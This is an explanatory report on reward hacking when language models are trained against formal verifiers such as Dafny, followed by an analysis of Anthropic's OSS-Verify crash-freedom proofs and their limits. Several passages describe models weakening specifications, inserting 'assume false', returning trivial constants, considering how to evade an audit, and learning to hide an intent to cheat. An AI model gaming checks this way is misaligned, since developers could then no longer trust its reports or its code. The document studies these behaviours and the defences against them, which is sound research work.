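In the experiments described so far, a verifier checked the work of language models that were already trained. Developers can also use a verifier to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program gives each attempt a score called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

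A verifier works well as a source of reward because it can score thousands of programs without a human judge and, unless it has a bug, never accepts a false proof. However, every program that meets the specification earns the reward, including programs the developer would reject. A model can therefore learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on an automatic measure without doing the task the measure is meant to assess.

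A model can earn the reward with a valid proof through either specification tampering or specification hacking. If a sorting task's only postcondition is that the result be in order, the model could tamper by replacing that postcondition with "true", or hack the specification by always returning an empty list.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), used a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the first experiment, each group had eight attempts. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did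 not verify, and 0 if it did not compile or if a check found tampering.

Suppose the specification for a task is weak and the model makes eight attempts. Seven address the real problem and compile but do not verify. The eighth returns a constant and verifies. The average reward is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.30, so the constant has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other attempts has −0.38. Training then favours the constant over seven programs that may have been nearly right. This can happen even if the model hits on the loophole by chance.

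Tasks with weak specifications can also dominate the early stages of training. When all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward is pass or fail and each attempt passes with probability p, a group contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is about 15% when p is 2% and 99% when p is 50%. A hard task with a faithful specification therefore rarely contributes at first, while a task that a simple program can satisfy may contribute almost every time.

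### Weak specifications in a Dafny training run

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications and tested it on another 265. The average reward on the test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which the thesis reports as 2.2% and 58.1%. Programs that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, so these percentages are not exactly the shares of programs that verified. An average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% verified, while the initial 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that only compiled.

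Tan read the model's answers to five test problems at successive stages of training to see where the gains came from. The answers that passed the verifier were mostly short, and the model increasingly repeated the same few templates. In one problem, Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result is not negative, and the model satisfied it by returning 0.

Tampering already earned no reward. A check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected programs containing `assume false` or `{:verify false}`. Returning 0 is specification hacking, and it passes this check because it leaves the specification unchanged and uses no forbidden constructs. It also meets the thesis's definition of "strict success", which requires only those two conditions.

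In another problem, the model had to write a program to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification included a helper function that computed a·b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, because the model did not have to work out the algorithm. That defeats the purpose of a training exercise, but if the helper is correct, so is the program, and a developer who wanted the area would have no reason to reject it. Only the first example shows a specification accepting a program that the developer would not want.

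Five problems are too few to show how much of the increase came from hacking. Tan responded by filtering the training tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first experiment. The other 481 did not necessarily all have weak specifications, since a task could also fail for being too easy. The ratings also depend on a language model's judgement.

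On the filtered tasks, the same training method raised the average test reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but that reward fell to 0.097 by the end of the run, and the reward on the training tasks also fell. The filtered tasks are harder and have fewer loopholes, and both lower the scores, so the difference from 0.581 does not measure hacking either.

Tan then trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, giving it up to four attempts per task and Dafny's error messages after each failure. The penalty for tampering was now 0.5. The share of test tasks the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan compares this with the 9.7% from the previous run, but that figure is an average reward for a single attempt by a smaller model.

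Training mainly improved the larger model's first attempts and taught it little about repair. In a log of 320 test episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt and only three after a failure. In about half of the episodes in the training log that began with a failed attempt, the model later produced empty or nearly empty replacements.

### When the model writes the specification

Passing the verifier is even weaker evidence that the code does what the developer intended if the model also writes the specification. In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), a model receives Dafny code and has to write a specification that the code satisfies. The postcondition "true" would pass for almost any code. Comparing the specification with an earlier version would not catch this, because there is no earlier version.

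Yan and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and distinguished specifications that only verified from those that were also stronger than a reference specification. The share of stronger specifications grew with reinforcement learning, which they take as a first sign that the models can find better specifications than the ones they learned from.

The comparison is only as reliable as the reference specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specifications for the 20,000 functions in the training data, Dafny verified them, and people only spot-checked the results. Like any specification derived from code, a reference specification may also require a fault in the code.

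Yan and colleagues suggest a fuller approach, in which one process turns the user's request into a formal specification, another derives a specification from the code, and a verifier checks that the two are equivalent. A mismatch would reveal a possible mistake in the code, but the check would still miss anything the request left out. Their experiments cover only the step from code to specification.

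### A reward that ranks tampering below honest failure

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward under which models gain nothing by tampering. The models receive a fixed specification and write a program with its proof. They can run the verifier, read its errors and revise their work for up to 20 turns.

An audit examines every submission in two ways. A specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. It ignores changes in formatting but rejects any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. A proof check looks for assumptions, axioms and other instructions that make the verifier accept a claim without proving it. The score is then

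```
score = Ω
        − 1  if the specification check fails
        − 3  if the proof check fails
        + 2  if the program verifies and passes both checks
```

The obligation ratio Ω measures how much of the proof is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the weighted average of the share proved for each type of obligation. When the model has to write the whole program, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety properties such as array bounds have 0.5, and invariants and termination have 0.25.

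Suppose a specification has two postconditions and an invariant on a data structure, and a program satisfies the invariant but only one postcondition. The share satisfied is 0.5 for postconditions and 1 for invariants, so Ω = (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.6. The table compares this program with others that handle the unproved postcondition differently.

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
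|---|---|---|
| Prove it and change nothing else | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Leave it unproved | 0.75 / 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Weaken it until the program verifies | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Tell the verifier to assume it | 1 − 3 | −2 |

A complete proof of a weakened specification scores 0, so a partial proof of the original specification scores higher. Ma and colleagues state that tampering ranks below every honest attempt, but it ties with an honest attempt that proves nothing, which also scores 0.

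Other parts of the reward block further shortcuts. The software counts the obligations before the model starts, so adding an invariant that is just "true" doesn't raise the model's reward. When all obligations had equal weight, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case. Submitting nothing carries a penalty of 1.5, because without it the models submitted less and less often.

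Two logged episodes show how the audit works. In one, the model had to add proof annotations to a program that collects the even numbers from an array. Its reasoning described a sensible new invariant, but it submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because nothing remained to prove. The submission had removed the specification along with the code, so it scored 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. On the next attempt, the model restored the program, added the invariant and scored 3. The empty submission looks more like a slip than an attempt to cheat, but a reward based only on Dafny's verdict would still have reinforced it.

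In the other episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. A method had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x is more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model recognized this, inserted `assume false`, and acknowledged the problem in a comment. Dafny accepted the program. The model had also dropped another method from the task, so it received both penalties and scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. It then considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

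A developer would want to know that this specification is impossible, but the scoring does not reward the model for reporting this. The model could honestly get only partial credit, for the rest of the program.

On unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, training with this reward raised the largest model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the rate was 71.0%. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. After training, this share fell to nearly zero for the largest model.

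### What a frozen specification still omits

The audit can confirm that the specification is the original one, but not that the original is complete enough. Under this reward, the program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing would get the highest possible score, 3. It would earn 1 for Ω because it satisfies the only postcondition, and 2 for verifying without tampering. A program that solved the packing problem but narrowly failed verification would score at most 1. If the original specification for the earlier percentage function required only a non-negative result, a program that always returned 0 would also score 3, while one that returned −1 for missing data would fail.

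Fuller specifications reduce the problem. Ma and colleagues also trained on SWE-Proof, a benchmark in which each specification captures the behaviour that a fix for a real software issue requires. Half of them are at least 117 lines long, compared with 16 lines for DafnyBench. But each specification describes a formal model of the behaviour, which is separate from the project's code. When an agent also had to patch the project, 87.2% of the models verified at the last check, while 72.5% of the patches passed the project's tests.

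The proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss any that are not listed. The specification check does not need such a list, because it requires the specification to match a known original.

Freezing the specification can also block a good repair. In the Eiffel clock task described earlier, the precondition itself was wrong, and an audit that rejects every change to the specification would penalise the correction as tampering. A practical tool could instead send proposed changes to the developer and exclude them from the automatic score.

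### Stronger models and longer training

Longer training can increase or reduce reward hacking, depending on whether the reward distinguishes hacks from real solutions. In Tan's first experiment, a constant that satisfied a weak postcondition earned the same reward as a solution, and training led to short, repetitive answers. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the reward penalised tampering, and training almost eliminated it. Their results provide little evidence about specification hacking, because neither the verifier nor the audit can detect it.

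It is also unclear whether stronger models tamper more, since a model that can prove the real claim has little to gain from changing it. Ma and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same DafnyBench tasks for comparison, and 92.7% and 97.6% of their final programs passed both the verifier and the audit. Tampering can therefore explain at most the remaining 7.3% and 2.4%.

That reasoning does not extend to specification hacking. Claude Opus 4.7 is good at writing proofs, yet in the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues described earlier, it left most of its verified programs without a postcondition, probably in large part because of the prompt. A stronger model may be better at spotting what a specification leaves open, but it may also be better at understanding the description and doing what the developer meant. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have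 to give models of different strength the same weak specifications and judge their programs with tests that are not part of the reward.

Reading a model's reasoning may help detect hacking, as it did in the episode with the impossible specification. Using that reasoning in the reward is riskier. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalising a model for revealing its intention to cheat taught it to hide the intention, so they base their reward only on the submitted program.

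### Missing the intent without a reward

A model can also get the intent wrong without any reward for passing a verifier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to add the specifications needed to verify 303 C functions. Each model received three versions of every function, one with the intended behaviour described in ordinary language and two with formal preconditions and postconditions. The models answered once, without feedback from VeriFast, so they could not keep revising their answers until one passed.

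VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 resulting functions. The researchers found that 246 of the 2,727 (9.0%) contained changes to the code's behaviour or errors that stopped it compiling. Of these, 143 had compilation errors, which a verifier would reject, and 102 had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if` statement.

The models weakened the preconditions and postconditions in 116 cases, or 4% of the total. The type of input made a large difference.

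| How the model received the intent | Functions | Weakened conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 909 | 114 (12.5%) |
| Formal preconditions and postconditions | 1,818 | 2 (0.1%) |

When given an ordinary-language description, the models had to write the formal conditions themselves, so most of these cases are translation errors. The models almost never weakened formal conditions they were given, even though the prompt did not forbid changes.

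Some of the descriptions were also ambiguous, and the researchers who compared the conditions with the originals often disagreed, mainly about functions described in ordinary language. A model that misreads an ambiguous sentence has not exploited the verifier. The study cannot exclude every influence of reinforcement learning, because the models' general training may have included rewards for passing tests. It does show that unwanted changes can occur without optimisation against this verifier.

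Ma and colleagues' audit results also suggest this, since failures were common before their training began. Many of these failures may have been harmless. In the even-numbers episode, for instance, the audit first rejected the model for rewriting a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop.

Misunderstanding and reward hacking need different remedies. If a model has misunderstood a request, the developer can supply formal conditions or answer a question about an example, as with TiCoder. Penalties for tampering do not help, because the model may have left the specification alone and satisfied it honestly. If training has taught a model to exploit weak specifications, a clearer request may not change what it does. The people who train it need to remove or repair the tasks with weak specifications and judge its programs with checks that do not affect the reward.

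A model may write the same wrong program because it misunderstood the developer's intent or because it learned to exploit the specification. For example, a patch that returns 0 when there is no data may reflect a reasonable guess about an unwritten convention, or a habit that training reinforced because 0 so often passes. Comparing versions of the model from different stages of training can help tell these causes apart. If the share of verified programs that miss the intent stays about the same as the reward rises, misunderstanding is the more likely cause. If the share grows, the model is probably learning to exploit the specifications.

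## Patches proved never to crash: the OSS-Verify project

OSS-Verify is the largest known project in which an AI system repairs software and proves a formal property of the repaired version. Anthropic carried it out with Theorem, a formal methods company, and described it in October 2026 in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that developers need ways to prove their code free of them.

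In OSS-Verify, Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and uncovered hundreds of bugs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from a National University of Singapore group that has worked on fuzzing for about a decade, describes how the project works and criticises its choice of what to prove. It compares the project with seL4, a small operating-system core that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

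### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each therefore already had at least one fuzz harness, a program that feeds it generated inputs. OSS-Verify uses this harness as the specification, so the library's developers don't have to write anything new.

The pipeline first compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined. A read just past the end of a buffer might otherwise return whatever bytes come next, and the program might continue. The sanitizers turn that read into a crash, so proving that the program never crashes also rules out the errors they detect.

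Software then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem. In plain notation:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
for every modelled operating-system response and memory layout:
    the program ends normally, with no memory error
    and no failed assertion
```

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude writes a proof of the theorem in Rocq, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it. People do not need to read the proof, but they have to trust that the theorem states the right property, that the models match real hardware and Linux, and that the checker is sound.

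A theorem about a compiled program can cover runtime code that a theorem about its source code leaves out. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the overflow in Lean's runtime described earlier, which the theorems about the zlib library did not cover. OSS-Verify's theorem covers the compiled program, including any runtime code linked into it, so an overflow in that code would make the theorem false.

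If Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false, so it can't be proved. Claude then patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

Fuzzing would be unlikely to find some of the bugs. RBC-Ukraine describes a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. Other examples are a counter that could drop below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. Proving crash-freedom alone would not normally expose a logic error like that, so either a harness contained a suitable assertion or Claude noticed the problem while working on the code.

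### A patch that rejects valid files

Suppose a patch fixed the image decoder by rejecting every file larger than 1 MB. The patch would satisfy the theorem, because the decoder would return an error before reaching the faulty code, but people could no longer open large, valid images.

Whether the proof would then fail depends on what the harness does with the decoder's result. Many harnesses discard the result and end normally whether the decoder returns an image or an error, so the theorem holds for the patched program and would hold even if the decoder rejected every file.

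A harness that contains an assertion can do better. Lim and colleagues note that many harnesses check a higher-level property, such as compressing data and then decompressing it to get the original back. If C is the compressor and D the decompressor, the harness asserts that

D(C(x)) = x

for every input x below the size limit. A patch that made D reject all compressed files would break this assertion, and so would one that rejected only files above 1 MB, as long as some input compresses to more than that.

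The round trip still leaves some behavior unchecked. The compressor produces one file for each x, but a compression format usually allows many files that decompress to the same data. A patch could make D reject valid files written by other compressors, and the theorem would still hold. A patch could also make C and D both return their input unchanged, which would satisfy the equation for every x without compressing anything.

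Compression can fail for legitimate reasons, such as a lack of memory, so a harness may stop when C reports an error. A patch that made C fail every time would then satisfy the theorem without D ever running. To prevent this, the harness would have to specify when compression is allowed to fail.

### Safeguards against removing function

Lim and colleagues list three safeguards against patches that make a crash trivially impossible. The project penalises patches, gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs and audits every patch.

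The penalty discourages Claude from changing code that it could prove correct as it stands. It is less useful when the bug is real, because Claude then can't complete a proof without a patch. Both a careful repair and a patch that disables the feature incur a penalty, and the second may be the smaller change. Lim and colleagues do not say how large the penalty is or whether it depends on the size of the patch.

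Credit for proving which inputs a patch affects deals with the problem more directly. If P is the original program and P′ the patched one, the affected inputs are

A = {x : P′(x) differs from P(x)}.

If Claude proves that A contains only inputs on which P crashed, the patch meets the preservation condition described earlier. For the hypothetical decoder patch, an accurate description of A would include every valid image above 1 MB. An auditor could see the damage from that description without working it out from the code.

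This depends on what counts as a difference, which Lim and colleagues do not specify. Suppose the comparison covers only how the harness program ends. The program crashes on some large images with the original decoder, but always ends normally with the patched one. A would then contain only the inputs that used to crash the program, and a patch that rejects every large image would look like a perfect repair. The comparison has to include the decoded image to show that the patch rejects large images that used to decode correctly.

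The audit is therefore the main protection against a patch that removes something the harness does not check. Neither Lim and colleagues nor RBC-Ukraine gives the audit's results, examples of rejected patches or responses from maintainers, so their accounts do not show how well the audit worked. Zheng and colleagues' audit, described earlier, found many patches that had passed exploit replay and still broke something, but an older model wrote those patches, and exploit replay is a much weaker check.

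An auditor also has to check that the harness is unchanged. Because the pipeline generates a new theorem after each patch, a harness that called fewer functions would produce a theorem that is easier to prove. Repair tools do alter harnesses, as PatchAgent did in the video decoder example described earlier. The auditor could also run the library's own tests on the patched version, which would probably expose a decoder that rejected every file.

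### A second read past the end of the buffer

The objection in *Pre-QED* concerns bugs that the harness never reaches. A fuzz harness exists to feed bytes to a library efficiently, so it often makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream, reads from it and closes it. The library stores the stream's length as `cap` and the current position as `pos`, which starts at 0. In simplified form, the read function is:

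```
read up to len bytes into buf:
    if pos is at least cap, return 0
    if len is greater than cap, set len to cap
    copy len bytes, starting at data + pos, into buf
    add len to pos
    return len
```

The third line is wrong. It should limit `len` to the number of bytes remaining, `cap − pos`, instead of the length of the whole stream.

The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. During that read, `pos` is 0, so `cap` and `cap − pos` are equal and the mistake has no effect. Lim and colleagues report that OSS-Verify's proof succeeds for every input up to 64 MB.

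Another program might read a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time, which is an ordinary way to use such a function. The first read moves `pos` to 40. On the second read, `pos` is still less than 64, so the function does not return early or reduce `len`. It copies 40 bytes starting at position 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues wrote this library as an illustration, so it does not show that any of the 123 libraries has the same bug. However, RBC-Ukraine lists an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order of operations on file descriptors, so OSS-Verify can evidently find some faults of this kind if a harness happens to make the relevant calls.

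To measure how much the harnesses leave out, Lim and colleagues examined the 32 libraries with public proofs and compared harnesses for 29 of them. They calculated the share of each library's public functions that appear in the fuzz harness and in a broader harness of their own. The table shows six of the libraries and the average for all 29.

| Library | Purpose | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the new harness |
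|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | GIF images | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Network traffic capture | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | JSON data | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| Varnish | Web cache | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages count the functions that the harness uses, not how much of the library's code runs. A single call to a parser may run most of the code that matters for security. OSS-Verify also covered about two entry points per library on average, so several harnesses together may reach more functions than one. But a harness that includes every function may still call them in only one order, as Lim and colleagues point out for cgif. It is still misleading to call a library "verified" when the proof covers one use of a few functions.

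### Harnesses for every legal order of calls

Lim and colleagues propose what they call verification harnesses. Such a harness uses its input to choose which calls to make, rather than making a fixed series. In their example, one byte selects whether to open, read or close a stream, and the next supplies a length. This repeats until the input runs out, so different inputs produce different series of calls, including repeated reads.

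The harness has to follow the library's rules rather than call functions in a completely random order, because a program that reads from a closed stream may crash even if the library has no bug. It tracks whether a stream is open and skips any read or close when none is. It also limits the values passed to each function, so that a read never requests more bytes than the buffer can hold. It does not restrict the contents of the stream, because the library is supposed to reject malformed data.

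AI agents extract these rules from the code and documentation. They express the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for reading is

```
(not read) W open
and  G( close → X( (not read) W open ) )
```

Here G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and "p W q" means that p holds until q happens, or forever if q never does. So no read may happen before the stream is first opened, or between a close and the next open. The agents produced 234 such statements for the 29 libraries. The researchers assessed them with a language model and spot checks, then compared the harnesses with the documentation.

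With the new harness, the theorem for the stream library is false, because some input makes the harness open a 64-byte stream and read 40 bytes twice. The failed proof would point to the bug. Lim and colleagues also report that fuzzing libraries with their harnesses revealed new bugs, but they do not say how many.

The example does not cover every legal use. It takes the remainder after dividing the requested length by 64, so it can read at most 63 bytes at a time, although the buffer holds 64. It stores a stream's length in one byte, which limits streams to 255 bytes and rules out finding a fault that needs 64 MB of data, like the one in the image decoder. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, while Lim and colleagues say elsewhere that a program may have several. These may be simplifications for a short example, but the theorem, like a fuzz test, covers only the uses its harness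 includes.

Proofs for the new harnesses will also be harder. Claude can follow a program from start to finish when the series of calls is fixed, but to cover any number of calls it needs an invariant that holds after each one. For the stream library, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `cap`. The faulty function breaks it, since two reads of 40 bytes leave `pos` at 80 and `cap` at 64. Real libraries need invariants about linked data structures and which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and the proof must relate them to machine code. Lim and colleagues have not proved the theorems for the new harnesses, which they have published as challenges for others.

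### Wrong output without a crash

A proof covering every legal order of calls would still not show that the library returns the right data. Suppose an AI system must repair the stream library so that it passes the new harness. The table compares the original function with three possible patches, and its last column shows what happens to a program that reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time.

| Version | Theorem for the fuzz harness | Theorem for the new harness | Result of the second read |
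|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | false | 40 bytes, 16 of them from outside the stream |
| Limit the read to the remaining bytes | true | true | The last 24 bytes |
| Always copy from the start of the stream | true | true | The first 40 bytes again |
| Refuse to open any stream | true | true | No read takes place |

Copying from the start is safe because the original function already limits `len` to the length of the whole stream. But the program receives the same data twice and never gets the last 24 bytes. If the library never opens a stream, the harness skips every read, and the theorem holds vacuously.

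The harness could also check the output. Because it supplies the stream's contents, it could compare each piece with the bytes at the same position and require the pieces' lengths to add up to the stream's length. These checks would reject the patch that repeats the first 40 bytes. To reject the patch that never opens a stream, the harness would also have to require opening to succeed whenever enough memory is available and the stream has at least four bytes, the library's minimum.

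These checks are easy to write because a stream should return exactly what went into it. For an image decoder, someone would have to specify the correct colour of every pixel or provide a second decoder for comparison. Lim and colleagues mention properties richer than crash-freedom as future work.

Some serious bugs don't cause a crash. Help Net Security reports two that Anthropic found in its separate search for logic bugs. A flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a hardware security component, could let the chip run unverified firmware. A flaw in macOS could let a local user take ownership of files that a system safeguard does not protect. A proof that these programs never crash would not rule out either flaw. A patch for another bug could also introduce a similar flaw, and the proof would still hold.

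### Limits and warnings

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic emphasises that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The company does not claim that the verified libraries are free of bugs. The results apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their libraries built in, running in a model of Linux. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proofs as bounded. The 64 MB limit can be changed, but raising it requires regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

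Most people run these libraries on other processors, without sanitizers and often in programs with several threads. A bug in the source code will usually affect those uses too, so a repair can help there, but the theorem does not directly cover them. Where Claude had to change the library, the theorem covers only the patched version. Users of the official version remain affected until the maintainers adopt the patch or fix the bug another way.

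Cost is another limit, though Anthropic expects better models and reusing proofs to make verification cheaper. Reuse could help considerably when many programs depend on the same library, but a proof about one fixed series of calls is of little use to a program that makes different calls. The broader theorems that Lim and colleagues want would be easier to reuse but would cost more to prove.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that using AI to automate specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. They were speaking about the field in general. OSS-Verify derives its specification mechanically from an existing harness, so their warning applies more directly to *Pre-QED*, where AI agents decide which uses of a library are legal. If an agent wrongly excludes a legal use,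 the proof can miss a bug there.

Lim and colleagues reviewed their harnesses for this reason and found that they needed only light inspection and no rewriting. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries for encrypted communication, because each has more than 2,000 public functions and a harness for them would be too large to review properly. For libraries of that size, people would have to accept a narrower theorem or find a way to divide the specification into parts they can check.
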